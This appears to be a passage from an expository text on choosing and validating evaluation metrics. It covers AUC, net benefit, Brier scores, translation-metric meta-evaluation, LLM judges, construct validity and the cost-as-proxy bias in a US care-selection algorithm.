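Developers who don't know the costs often use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve shows how recall and the share of negative cases wrongly flagged change together as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, ignoring ties. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Calculating AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold or specifying costs, so everyone who uses the same data and model gets the same result.

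Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that AUC doesn't avoid the question of costs, because it lets the model answer it. For a calibrated model, AUC can be written as

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\text{average regret}}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where π is the share of positive cases. The average here covers different values of c, weighted by how often the model gives a forecast of that size.

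Suppose one program gives 80% of scans a probability below 2%, while another does so for only 30%. AUC then puts 80% of the weight on values of c below 2% for the first program and 30% for the second. Values of c below 2% mean that a missed tumour is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and whether that is true does not depend on which program a hospital is testing. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

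Hand proposed the H measure, which averages regret with the same weights for every model. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, emphasise that researchers can choose these weights to suit the problem. The original default was a bell-like curve centred on equal costs, which gives only 2.8% of the weight to values of c below 0.1, compared with 10% under the Brier score. This default gives almost no weight to the hospital's actual costs. Hand advises researchers with views about the costs to use their own weights and also report results under the default, so that others can compare them.

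Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that AUC is consistent as a measure of ranking, since the probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one does not depend on costs. Hand's criticism concerns the use of AUC to measure decision quality, and his derivation assumes that people always choose the best threshold for their costs.

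Flach and colleagues showed that AUC can measure decisions consistently if people choose thresholds in another way. Suppose someone picks a case at random, uses its score as the threshold, and has costs that are unrelated to this choice. If the two classes are equally common and c is equally likely to take any value, the expected loss, on a scale where it equals the error rate when both errors cost the same, is

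$$\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

A perfect ranking still has an expected loss of 0.25 because many of the thresholds are bad. This answers the objection about inconsistency, but it would not be sensible for a hospital to choose its threshold this way. Still, Flach and colleagues are right that assuming the best threshold is optimistic, since the threshold that worked best on old data may not work best on new patients.

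Ranking is exactly what matters when capacity is fixed. Suppose an intensive care unit has K free beds and P patients need one. If TP of the K chosen patients need a bed, there are K − TP false positives and P − TP false negatives, and the total cost is

$$c(K-TP) + (1-c)(P-TP) = cK + (1-c)P - TP$$

Only the last term depends on the model. Whatever c is, the best model is the one that gives the most beds to patients who need them, so it has the highest precision and recall among the top K. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC when the number of beds isn't known in advance. If a doctor can instead treat every patient above a threshold, the number of patients treated depends on the costs.

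### Net benefit

When the threshold is known, medical researchers often use net benefit. With a threshold of t, it is

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Suppose a model flags 500 of 1,000 patients, 300 of them correctly, at a threshold of 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so each false positive cancels out a ninth of a true positive:

$$\frac{300}{1000} - \frac{200}{1000} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.278$$

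This is as good as finding about 278 of the patients with the disease and flagging nobody else.

Net benefit also makes it easy to check whether the model is worth using. Suppose 320 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. Treating everyone would give a net benefit of 0.32 − 0.68/9, or 0.244, and treating nobody would give 0. The model adds only 0.033 to the better of these simple policies. Its regret is 0.038, and the two measures are related by

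$$\text{Net benefit} = \pi - \frac{R(t)}{1-t}$$

On the same patients and at the same threshold, they always rank models in the same order.

Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, argue that doctors can answer the question that net benefit requires, for example how many biopsies they would do at most to find one cancer. A threshold of 10% means up to ten biopsies. Assel and Vickers think it is much harder to choose a weight for recall in an F score.

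One comparison of two cancer tests used a population in which 20% of patients have cancer. The first test had a recall of 60% and correctly cleared 90% of healthy patients, while the second had a recall of 99% but cleared only 47%. The first had the higher F1, 0.60 to 0.48, but at a threshold of 10% the second had the higher net benefit, 0.151 to 0.111. At that threshold, the first test was no better than doing a biopsy on everyone, which also had a net benefit of 0.111. Yet a search for the F score in medical papers found fewer than 100 for 2013 and almost 3,000 for 2023.

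### A plausible range of costs

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) showed that the Brier score can also favour the wrong test. In its example, cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but leaving cancer in them is dangerous, so a low threshold makes sense. The table compares two tests with two simple policies. The last column, calculated from the tests' error rates, gives the average regret when c is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 20%.

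| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | Average regret, 5% to 20% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 50% recall that clears 95% of healthy patients | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Test with 95% recall that clears 50% of healthy patients | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.059 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.100 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0 | 0.175 |

The Brier score ranks the test that misses half of the cancers above the other test, and treating nobody far above treating everyone. Net benefit reverses both rankings. AUC is 0.725 for both tests, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

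The Brier scores in the table treat a positive result as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as 0%, which heavily penalizes a test with many false alarms. When Assel and colleagues instead used the proportion of patients with each result who actually had cancer as the forecast, the scores moved closer together, to 0.117 and 0.139, but their order stayed the same. They have used the Brier score to compare early versions of models, and object only to using it to decide which test doctors should adopt.

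Assel and colleagues blame the score's dependence on how common the disease is, while Flores and colleagues blame averaging over costs that no doctor would consider plausible. The table supports the second explanation. For a test that only gives yes or no, the average regret is the regret at the average value of c. Over the full range from 0 to 1, c averages 50%, so the Brier score is the same as the error rate. Over the range from 5% to 20%, c averages 12.5%, and the test with 95% recall does better.

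Flores and colleagues therefore propose averaging regret only over a plausible range, from a to b. There is no need to calculate it separately for each cost. One can replace every forecast below a with a and every forecast above b with b, compute the Brier score, and subtract the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same treatment. With the factor of 2 restored, the average regret is

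$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\left[\text{Brier score of clipped forecasts} - \text{Brier score of clipped outcomes}\right]$$

The result is still a proper scoring rule, but it no longer distinguishes between forecasts on the same side of the range of plausible thresholds. If every plausible threshold is below 20%, forecasts of 40% and 90% lead to the same treatment, so losing this distinction doesn't affect the decision.

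When Flores and colleagues repeated the comparison by Assel and colleagues on a million simulated patients, the bounded score ranked the tests and models in almost the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold. The main exception was treating everyone, which does badly at thresholds near 20%. But the simulation seems to contain a mistake. The model labelled "well calibrated" scored worse than one that underestimated risk, although the two ranked patients equally well. A proper scoring rule shouldn't produce that result with so many patients, so the first model was probably not well calibrated. This doesn't affect the figures for the two tests, which anyone can work out by hand.

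Flores and colleagues also tried the method on a real disagreement about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before doctors offer her the drug tamoxifen. Published thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models, one of which they had tuned to a threshold of 2%. Over all costs, the tuned model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over the range from 1.66% to 3%, its bounded score was about 18% better than theirs. Small changes to the range didn't alter this ranking, but a much wider range would have, since the tuned model does badly at high thresholds. People who use a bounded score should therefore choose the range before they see the results.

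One could also average net benefit over the range, but that would measure something slightly different. Net benefit holds fixed the value of treating a sick patient, after subtracting the burden of treatment. Flores and colleagues instead hold fixed the harm of untreated disease and let the burden of treatment vary. They argue that this suits prostate cancer, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about side effects. Between 5% and 20%, the choice makes little difference, because the two measures differ by a factor of 1/(1 − t), which only rises from 1.05 to 1.25.

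### Thirty-two measures and one ovarian cancer model

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures for medical models that predict whether a patient has or will get a condition. It used two criteria. The first was whether the measure is proper, meaning that no incorrect model can beat the correct one on average. The second was whether it has a clear purpose, either describing the forecasts statistically or correctly accounting for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither. The version published in The Lancet Digital Health, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), has the same counts and recommendations.

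Accuracy fails the first criterion at most thresholds doctors would use. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a group of patients have a true risk of 20%. A correct model flags them all and is right about 20% of them. A model that wrongly puts their risk at 5% clears them all and is right about 80% of them. The worse model gets the higher accuracy because accuracy doesn't reflect the costs that led doctors to choose a threshold of 10%.

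Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and more advanced surgery. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the results were:

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 | 164 |
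| Low risk | 20 | 296 |

The model's accuracy was 0.79, its F1 was 0.82 and its AUC was 0.91. Its net benefit was 0.44, out of a maximum of 0.49, the share of malignant tumours. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. Using the model instead would have spared 296 women advanced surgery that they didn't need, which at this threshold is equivalent to about 33 true positives, but it would have missed 20 malignant tumours. The gain is therefore about 13 true positives among 894 women, and the accuracy, F1 and AUC don't show how small it is.

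The gain depends on the threshold. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, and the model beat both simple policies throughout that range. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so each surgeon can look up the net benefit at their own threshold.

The case also shows how relying on an improper measure such as accuracy can lead developers to reject a correction that improves a model's probabilities. ADNEX underestimated the risk in these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, every strictly proper measure improved, but most summary measures of classification, a group that includes accuracy and F1, got markedly worse. The correction moved more women above the 10% threshold, which caught more cancers but also caused more false alarms.

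They recommend that researchers always report four things:

- AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with how often the event happened
- net benefit, with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition

AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it isn't enough on its own. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues accept the Brier score and log loss for comparing models on the same data, but they think separate results for ranking and calibration are usually more informative.

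Andrew Vickers, who helped introduce decision curves in 2006, is an author of this review and of both papers by Assel, so the three papers are not independent support for net benefit. However, the arithmetic is easy to check, and Flores and colleagues derive the same formula from regret.

### What researchers use instead

Flores and colleagues suggest choosing a metric by asking whether people can decide each case separately and whether they know the threshold or the number of places in advance.

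| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number known | Net benefit | Precision or recall among the top K |
| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score or log loss, preferably over a plausible range | AUC |

A survey covered 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with binary classifiers, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT. At CHIL, accuracy appeared in 33.6% and AUC in 78.8%. Fewer than 15% of the papers used proper scoring rules.

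Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, coded the papers. A stronger model checked the ones it marked as relevant, and people checked only a handful. They found the counts for accuracy and AUC reliable, so the broad pattern is probably right. The figure for proper scoring rules is less reliable because the model had to summarise each paper using a fixed list of metric names that included neither the Brier score nor net benefit. The list did include mean squared error, which is the same calculation as the Brier score when the forecasts are probabilities, but the model may not have matched the two. The list also included cross-entropy, another name for log loss, which many researchers use only to train their models.

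Flores and colleagues also believe that most of these papers concern separate decisions with uncertain thresholds, and that accuracy and AUC are therefore usually the wrong choice. The evidence for this is weaker than the counts. The stronger model classified most of the decisions as separate, but the researchers left that result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning. They also did not ask either model whether the people who would use each classifier knew their costs.

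## Checking a metric against human judgements and other measures

Researchers can derive net benefit because a biopsy shows whether a patient had cancer, and doctors can say how many needless operations they would accept to treat one cancer. Nothing comparable shows whether a translation is good, and most metrics for generated text have no derivation. Researchers can still support these metrics with evidence that their scores agree with the judgements of people who have read the text and with other measures of the same construct. This kind of testing is called meta-evaluation.

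### How a meta-evaluation works

In a translation competition, every system translates the same sentences. People rate the translations on a fixed scale, and each metric also scores them. The last step is to calculate how closely the scores agree with the ratings, and the result depends heavily on what one compares.

To measure agreement by system, researchers average each system's ratings and its metric scores, then correlate the averages. To measure agreement by item, they correlate the metric scores and ratings of the translations of each source sentence, then average the correlations over all sentences. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports both measures for data from the annual WMT competitions. On the 2022 English-to-German data, with 14 systems and 1,315 source texts, the 2022 version of COMET had a correlation of 0.92 by system but only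 0.45 by item.

The two figures differ because errors on single sentences largely cancel out when averaged. COMET's scores are therefore good evidence of which of two systems translates better overall, but weak evidence of whether a particular translation is fit to publish.

The correlation by system is also less certain than it looks, because it is calculated from only 14 pairs of numbers. If the 14 systems were a random sample of possible systems, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.77 to 0.98. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of systems a metric puts in the right order, took only 14 different values for the 31 metrics on this data, so many metrics tied.

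A metric's correlation with human ratings should also be compared with how well the raters agree among themselves. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a correlation of 0.6 is poor or close to the best possible. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.5. By the formula for reliability, half of the variance in one rater's scores is then noise, and even a perfect metric would correlate with that rater's scores at only √0.5, or 0.71. A metric that reaches 0.6 would predict a rater's scores better than a second rater does. Averaging four raters' scores would raise the maximum correlation to 0.89.

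### High correlations for the wrong reasons

A few very bad systems can be enough to produce a high correlation between a metric and human ratings. Suppose the ratings and metric scores of ten good systems are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of one point. Two bad systems vary in the same way but are eight points lower on both. The correlation across all twelve is 0.90, but the metric is useless for choosing among the ten good systems, the only ones anyone would consider.

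Something like this may have happened to prismSrc, one of the metrics in the data that Gao and colleagues used. For English to Chinese in 2023, its ordinary correlation by system was 0.93, but its rank correlation, which is much less sensitive to outliers, was 0.17. A few outlying systems would explain the gap. For Japanese to English in the same year, the ordinary correlation was −0.77. Researchers can check for this by plotting the systems and recalculating the correlation without the worst ones.

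A bias that raters and metric share is harder to detect. Suppose raters' scores depend equally on the quality of an answer and on its length, and the two are unrelated. A program that merely counts words would then correlate with the ratings at 0.71. Adding more answers or more raters with the same bias wouldn't lower this figure. But among answers of the same length, the correlation would be zero, so comparing answers of similar length would expose the problem. (If users want longer answers because they contain more information, length is part of quality, and the raters are right to reward it.)

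### Human labels saved

Gao and colleagues propose that metrics should reduce the number of human ratings an evaluation needs, not replace them. Their method, prediction-powered evaluation, combines a small set of L sentences that people have rated with a larger set of U sentences that only the metric has scored. It estimates the difference in quality between two systems as

$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d}_L + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_U - \bar{f}_L)$$

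where d̄ is the average difference in human ratings, f̄ is the average difference in metric scores, and λ is a weight calculated from the data.

Suppose people rate 100 sentences and put system A ahead by 2.0 points. A's lead on the metric is 1.0 points for those sentences and 1.5 for 10,000 others. The 100 sentences were apparently a little unfavourable to A, so with λ = 0.8 we add 0.8 times the 0.5-point difference, which raises the estimate to 2.4. If the metric were biased and gave A five extra points on every sentence, both metric leads would rise by five and the estimate would stay the same. The metric can be badly biased without biasing the comparison, as long as the rated sentences are a random sample.

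The benefit depends on r, the correlation over sentences between the two differences, human and metric. With the best choice of λ, the share of human labels saved, for the same precision, is

$$\frac{U}{L+U}\, r^2$$

When sentences with only metric scores (U) far outnumber those with human ratings (L), U/(L + U) is close to 1, and the number of labels needed falls to 1 − r² of the original. With a correlation of 0.6, that is 64%. If there are 200 rated sentences and 800 others, the same correlation reduces the number only to 71%. Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of at least 0.71.

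Existing metrics are far from that. The table shows the savings for the best metric on each of six test sets and for BLEU. The savings are averaged over all pairs of systems and assume that metric scores are plentiful. Like COMET, MetricX and CometKiwi are trained on human ratings.

| Test set | Best metric | Labels saved | Labels saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
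| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX | 12.4% | 4.3% |

A team that would otherwise need 1,000 ratings for English to German could manage with about 845. These savings are much smaller than system-level correlations above 0.9 would suggest. The 2020 version of COMET had a higher system-level correlation than MetricX on the German data (0.96 against 0.94), but saved only 9.1% of the labels. To save labels, a metric must track which system did better on each sentence. Most metrics correlate better with the ratings of a single system than with the difference between two, probably because they partly detect how hard a sentence is, and that difficulty cancels out when comparing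 two systems' translations of the same sentence.

Gao and colleagues tested the method by treating all the human ratings in each test set as the truth and drawing samples from them. When they used only GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model to grade translations, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. When they combined GEMBA with human ratings, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than with human ratings alone. They also counted how many labels each metric actually saved in reaching a given statistical power. Across metrics, the correlation between these counts and the predicted savings ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the test set.

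The standard test can produce too many false positives when samples are small. In simulations with 20 rated sentences and no true difference, it found a significant difference up to 12% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, kept the rate close to 5%.

The saving can be measured in hours of work, even if the metric's scores have no physical meaning. If rating a sentence takes two minutes, 155 fewer ratings save about five hours, which a team can compare with the time and money needed to run the metric. But the method still estimates the ratings people would have given, so if the raters reward length, it estimates a length-biased quantity with fewer ratings. Gao and colleagues tested only translation and did not model disagreement between raters.

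### Agreement with some measures and not others

Researchers can check a metric against other metrics as well as human ratings. Two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other (convergent evidence), and more strongly than either does with a history quiz (discriminant evidence). If all benchmarks correlated equally, the scores might reflect general ability or just model size, and researchers would have no grounds for saying that the two benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning.

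Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for both kinds of evidence in the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems. The rank correlation between tasks averaged 0.64, but it reached 0.93 between two tasks that involve recalling details from lists and fell to 0.11 between a task about sports and one about who is lying. Much of the agreement came from model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

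To find out which abilities might lie behind the scores, Kearns used factor analysis, a method from psychology. It explains a model's scores x on all the tasks by a few hidden abilities f:

$$x = Lf + e$$

The loadings in the matrix L measure how much each task depends on each ability, and e is error specific to each task. High loadings of similar tasks on the same ability would be convergent evidence, and low loadings of other tasks on that ability would be discriminant evidence. Kearns's own version, the structured capabilities model, makes each ability depend on the logarithm of the evaluated model's number of parameters. It also replaces the percentages with a logistic scale, on which a rise from 90% to 95% is larger than a rise from 50% to 55%.

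The ordinary analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns describes these three roughly as simple counting and parsing, intuition about meaning (such as detecting sarcasm), and keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was a stand-in for size.

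The results don't quite support that conclusion. When Kearns used the logistic scale but left out model size, the factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. The change of scale alone therefore broke up the dominant factor. This is the problem of unequal steps again, since treating percentage points as equal can make several abilities look like one. The three factors also rise one after another as models get larger, so they may partly separate easy tasks from hard ones rather than one kind of reasoning from another.

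Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. For the best-scoring fifth of models, the structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that ignores task-specific error and 3.56 for model size alone. The structured model did better than the rival method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The comparison still shows that scores on other tasks predict performance much better than size does.

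All 19 tasks are multiple choice, so a model that handles this format badly would score lower on all of them. Agreement between tests that share a format is therefore weaker convergent evidence than agreement between tests with different formats, such as a multiple-choice test and a set of written proofs.

### Language models as judges

The case for using language models as judges rests mostly on convergent evidence. Chehbouni and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the practice: that the models can stand in for human judges, are competent evaluators, can work at a large scale, and are cheap.

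The first assumption depends on the quality of the human ratings, and researchers have never agreed on how to collect them. For example, many papers validate judges against SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to consider the grammar and writing of individual sentences. One later paper asked a model to score fluency from 1 to 3 and included word choice and structure. Another asked which of two summaries was more fluent, without defining the word. A correlation with the original ratings therefore partly measures whether the model's criteria happened to match the raters' instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that correlations can look artificially high when the raters were uncertain.

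The competence of LLM judges is doubtful because they often confuse one criterion with another, such as fluency with relevance. Correlating their scores with human judgements separately for each criterion can miss this failure of discriminant validity. Studies have also found that LLM judges favour longer answers. Many of them explain their scores, but researchers have mostly checked whether the explanations are coherent, not whether they describe how the model arrived at the score.

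Using models as judges at scale creates further problems when related models write the training data, grade the answers during training and then evaluate the result, because judges tend to prefer text from their own model family. On cost, Chehbouni and colleagues recall that researchers once welcomed Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, as a cheap and scalable source of human ratings, but later found that its data had declined in quality. Their paper, an argument built on earlier studies, establishes that these problems occur but not how often they affect current judges.

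The WMT data allow a direct check on two versions of GEMBA:

| Test set | Correlation by system | Correlation by item | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 9.0% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 6.2% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 6.9% |

GEMBA ranked near the middle of the metrics for labels saved on all three test sets. Gao and colleagues published these figures in August 2026, but the judges date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may well do better. The figures also measure agreement with the competition's raters, who may disagree with, for example, a lawyer checking a translated contract.

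Social scientists now use language models to measure things like sentiment and ideology. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used models this way, covering 50 measurement tasks. For more than three quarters of the tasks, the papers' researchers compared the model's output with some other measurement of the same concept. For eight tasks, they reported no validation. Of the other 42 tasks, 28 had only one kind of validation.

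The comparisons were often weak. The human coders ranged from experts to students and crowdworkers, and many papers didn't report which they had used. Eight tasks used off-the-shelf software for the comparison, and for six, nobody had checked that the software worked for that purpose. One comparison covered 50 posts out of 68,000. If 5% of posts were offensive, a sample of 50 would contain only two or three of them. Many papers also reported raw percentage agreement, which, like accuracy, can be high for a model that never flags anything.

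The researchers didn't define the concept for 29 of the tasks. One study just asked the model whether a post was offensive. High agreement between the model and the coders would then mean that they share an idea of offensiveness, but readers wouldn't know what that idea is.

### When two rates are comparable

A judge that agrees well with people can still produce scores that aren't comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* makes this argument about attack success rates, which measure how often deliberate attempts to make an AI system misbehave succeed. Researchers use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another. The paper distinguishes the observed rate from the quantity it estimates, and sets two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. It must make sense to compare the two quantities, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own.

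The paper compares this to a medical trial. If 65% of patients are alive two years after a new treatment and 40% are alive three years after the old one, we can't tell whether the new treatment is better. Enrolling more patients would make both percentages more precise, but they still wouldn't be comparable because they measure survival over different periods.

Two AI evaluations can report misbehaviour rates that aren't comparable, and this can go unnoticed because the rates have the same name. The rule for combining repeated attempts matters, as it does for benchmark scores. A system that misbehaves in 5% of independent attempts has a rate of about 40% if an evaluator makes ten attempts per request and counts the request when any attempt produces misbehaviour. Two rates are comparable only if they use the same definition of misbehaviour, mix of requests, conditions and rule for combining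 attempts.

The second condition can fail because of the judge. Suppose two systems each misbehave in 20% of cases, and the judge never raises a false alarm. If the judge detects 90% of the first system's misbehaviour but only 60% of the second's, because the second's is more subtly worded, the measured rates are 18% and 12%. The second system looks safer, and the judge's overall agreement with people across both systems would not show why. Evaluators should therefore check the judge's agreement with people separately for each system.

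A precise definition isn't enough to make a metric valid either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the deliberately absurd example of counting an answer as misbehaviour if it contains the word "hibiscus". Evaluators could measure this perfectly, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

### Where the evidence applies and when it expires

A good result in one meta-evaluation may not carry over to the next. CometKiwi saved more labels than any other metric for English to Chinese in 2023, but it saved only 2.5% of labels for Czech to Ukrainian in 2024, when 21 of the other 24 metrics did better. The raters also used a different method in 2024, so the languages may not be the only reason for the difference. Either way, someone who needs a metric for Czech should look for evidence from Czech.

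Evidence that a metric agrees with human ratings also goes out of date as systems improve, even if the metric stays the same. A metric's correlation with human ratings, like the reliability of a test, falls when the systems are closer together in quality. If the standard deviation of the systems' average quality shrinks from 10 points to 3 while the standard deviation of the metric's errors stays at 5, the system-level correlation drops from 0.89 to 0.51.

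The abilities behind the scores may change too. Kearns warns that language models are a less stable population than human test takers, because new models quickly replace old ones and companies may release only those that test well. The leaderboard that supplied Kearns's data closed in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't cover newer models' progress in reasoning and working as agents. Developers may also have tuned newer systems to the metric, in which case correlations measured on older systems are too high for the newer ones.

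The safest response is to keep collecting some human ratings of current systems. Prediction-powered evaluation already requires these ratings, and they keep the comparison between systems unbiased even if the metric becomes less accurate. If the metric's correlation with human differences falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the saving in human ratings shrinks from 36% to 4%. A team that relied on the metric alone could get a biased comparison and might not notice that the correlation had fallen.

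## Choosing and validating a metric with the people who rely on it

The people who rate translations for a competition rarely have to use them. To find a metric for a particular decision, a team can instead start with its stakeholders, the people who make the decision or feel its effects. For the hospital and its tumour program, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Name the decision and the people it affects. The hospital is deciding whether radiologists can stop reading the scans that the program clears, which matters to patients, radiologists and whoever pays for biopsies.
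2. State what each of these people wants to achieve or avoid.
3. Choose a measure for each objective.
4. Find out how much of one objective people would give up for another.
5. Try the resulting metric on cases where people already know which program they prefer.
6. After deployment, check whether good scores went with good outcomes.

Researchers have tested some of these steps with real people or real data, and have only proposed ways to carry out others.

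### From objectives to measures

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complain that people usually give too little thought to how they will measure their objectives. They distinguish natural, constructed and proxy measures. A natural measure, such as the number of deaths or the cost in dollars, is already in general use and measures the objective directly. People construct a measure when no natural one exists, for example a five-step scale of how much a false alarm distresses a patient. A proxy measures something related to the objective, as recall does when a hospital wants fewer patients to die of cancer.

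Keeney and Gregory want measures to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Recall does not do very well:

| Criterion | Question | Recall as a measure of preventing cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Does a score correspond to clear consequences? | Partly. 80% could refer to tumours or to patients |
| Comprehensive | Does it cover everything that matters for the objective? | No. A tumour that surgeons can still remove counts as much as one that nobody can treat |
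| Direct | Does it describe the outcome people care about? | No. Finding a tumour prevents a death only if treatment follows and works |
| Operational | Can people get the data and make trade-offs with the measure? | They can get the data. Trade-offs are harder, because a point of recall is half a tumour in a test with 50 tumours and five in a test with 500 |
| Understandable | Can people grasp it and explain it to others? | Doctors can. A patient may think it means that 80% of flagged scans show cancer |

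Counting deaths would be more direct, but it would take years, and many other things affect who dies. A reasonable compromise is the number of treatable cancers the program misses per thousand scans. This is still a proxy, but it leaves out untreatable tumours, and doctors can weigh it against the number of biopsies.

Stating the objective can be the hardest part of choosing a metric. *EvalAssist* (2025) describes a tool for writing the criteria by which a language model grades text. In studies with users, people defined subjective criteria in widely different ways. Some fitted their criterion too closely to a single example, while others left it so vague that the grading model had to interpret it. Trying a criterion on several new examples would expose both problems.

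### Predicting cost instead of need

The American software that selected patients for an extra-care programme by their predicted costs shows how much damage a proxy can do. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the software's scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider whether their patients would benefit.

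At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged $8,442 a year in costs and 1.90 active chronic illnesses, while white patients averaged $7,540 and 1.20. The health system therefore spent about $4,400 per illness on Black patients and $6,300 on white patients, though this comparison is crude because some illnesses cost more to treat than others. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits.

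According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of costs and chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, but that assumption is still untested. Some very sick patients may gain little from a care coordinator, while a less sick patient who keeps missing appointments may gain a lot. To test the assumption, researchers would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme.

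If asked who needs extra care, few nurses or patients would have named the patients who cost the most. But insurers and hospital managers also rely on such software, and they care about costs. Consulting only these buyers might not have revealed the problem with using cost to measure need.

### Working out trade-offs from people's choices

Even with good measures, somebody has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each tumour detected. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, proposed inferring this trade-off from people's choices, a method they call metric elicitation. A person compares the confusion matrices of two classifiers and picks the classifier they prefer, and an algorithm uses the answers to select the next pairs.

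The simplest version assumes that the person's metric has the form

$$\varphi = a \times TN + (1-a) \times TP$$

where TN and TP are the shares of all cases that are true negatives and true positives. A missed tumour is then (1 − a)/a times as bad as a false alarm. Like c in the formula for regret, a is also the best decision threshold, so finding someone's weights amounts to finding their favourite threshold. Moving the threshold away from the favourite, in either direction, makes the result steadily worse. The algorithm can therefore discard half of the remaining range in each round.

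Suppose a doctor's choices reflect the view that a missed tumour is four times as bad as a false alarm, so a is 0.2, although the doctor couldn't have given that number. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose patients' risks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Given any two thresholds, the doctor then prefers the one closer to 20%. Each round divides the range into quarters, and the doctor answers four questions comparing neighbouring thresholds.

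| Round | Thresholds compared | Favourite | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 25% | 0% to 50% |
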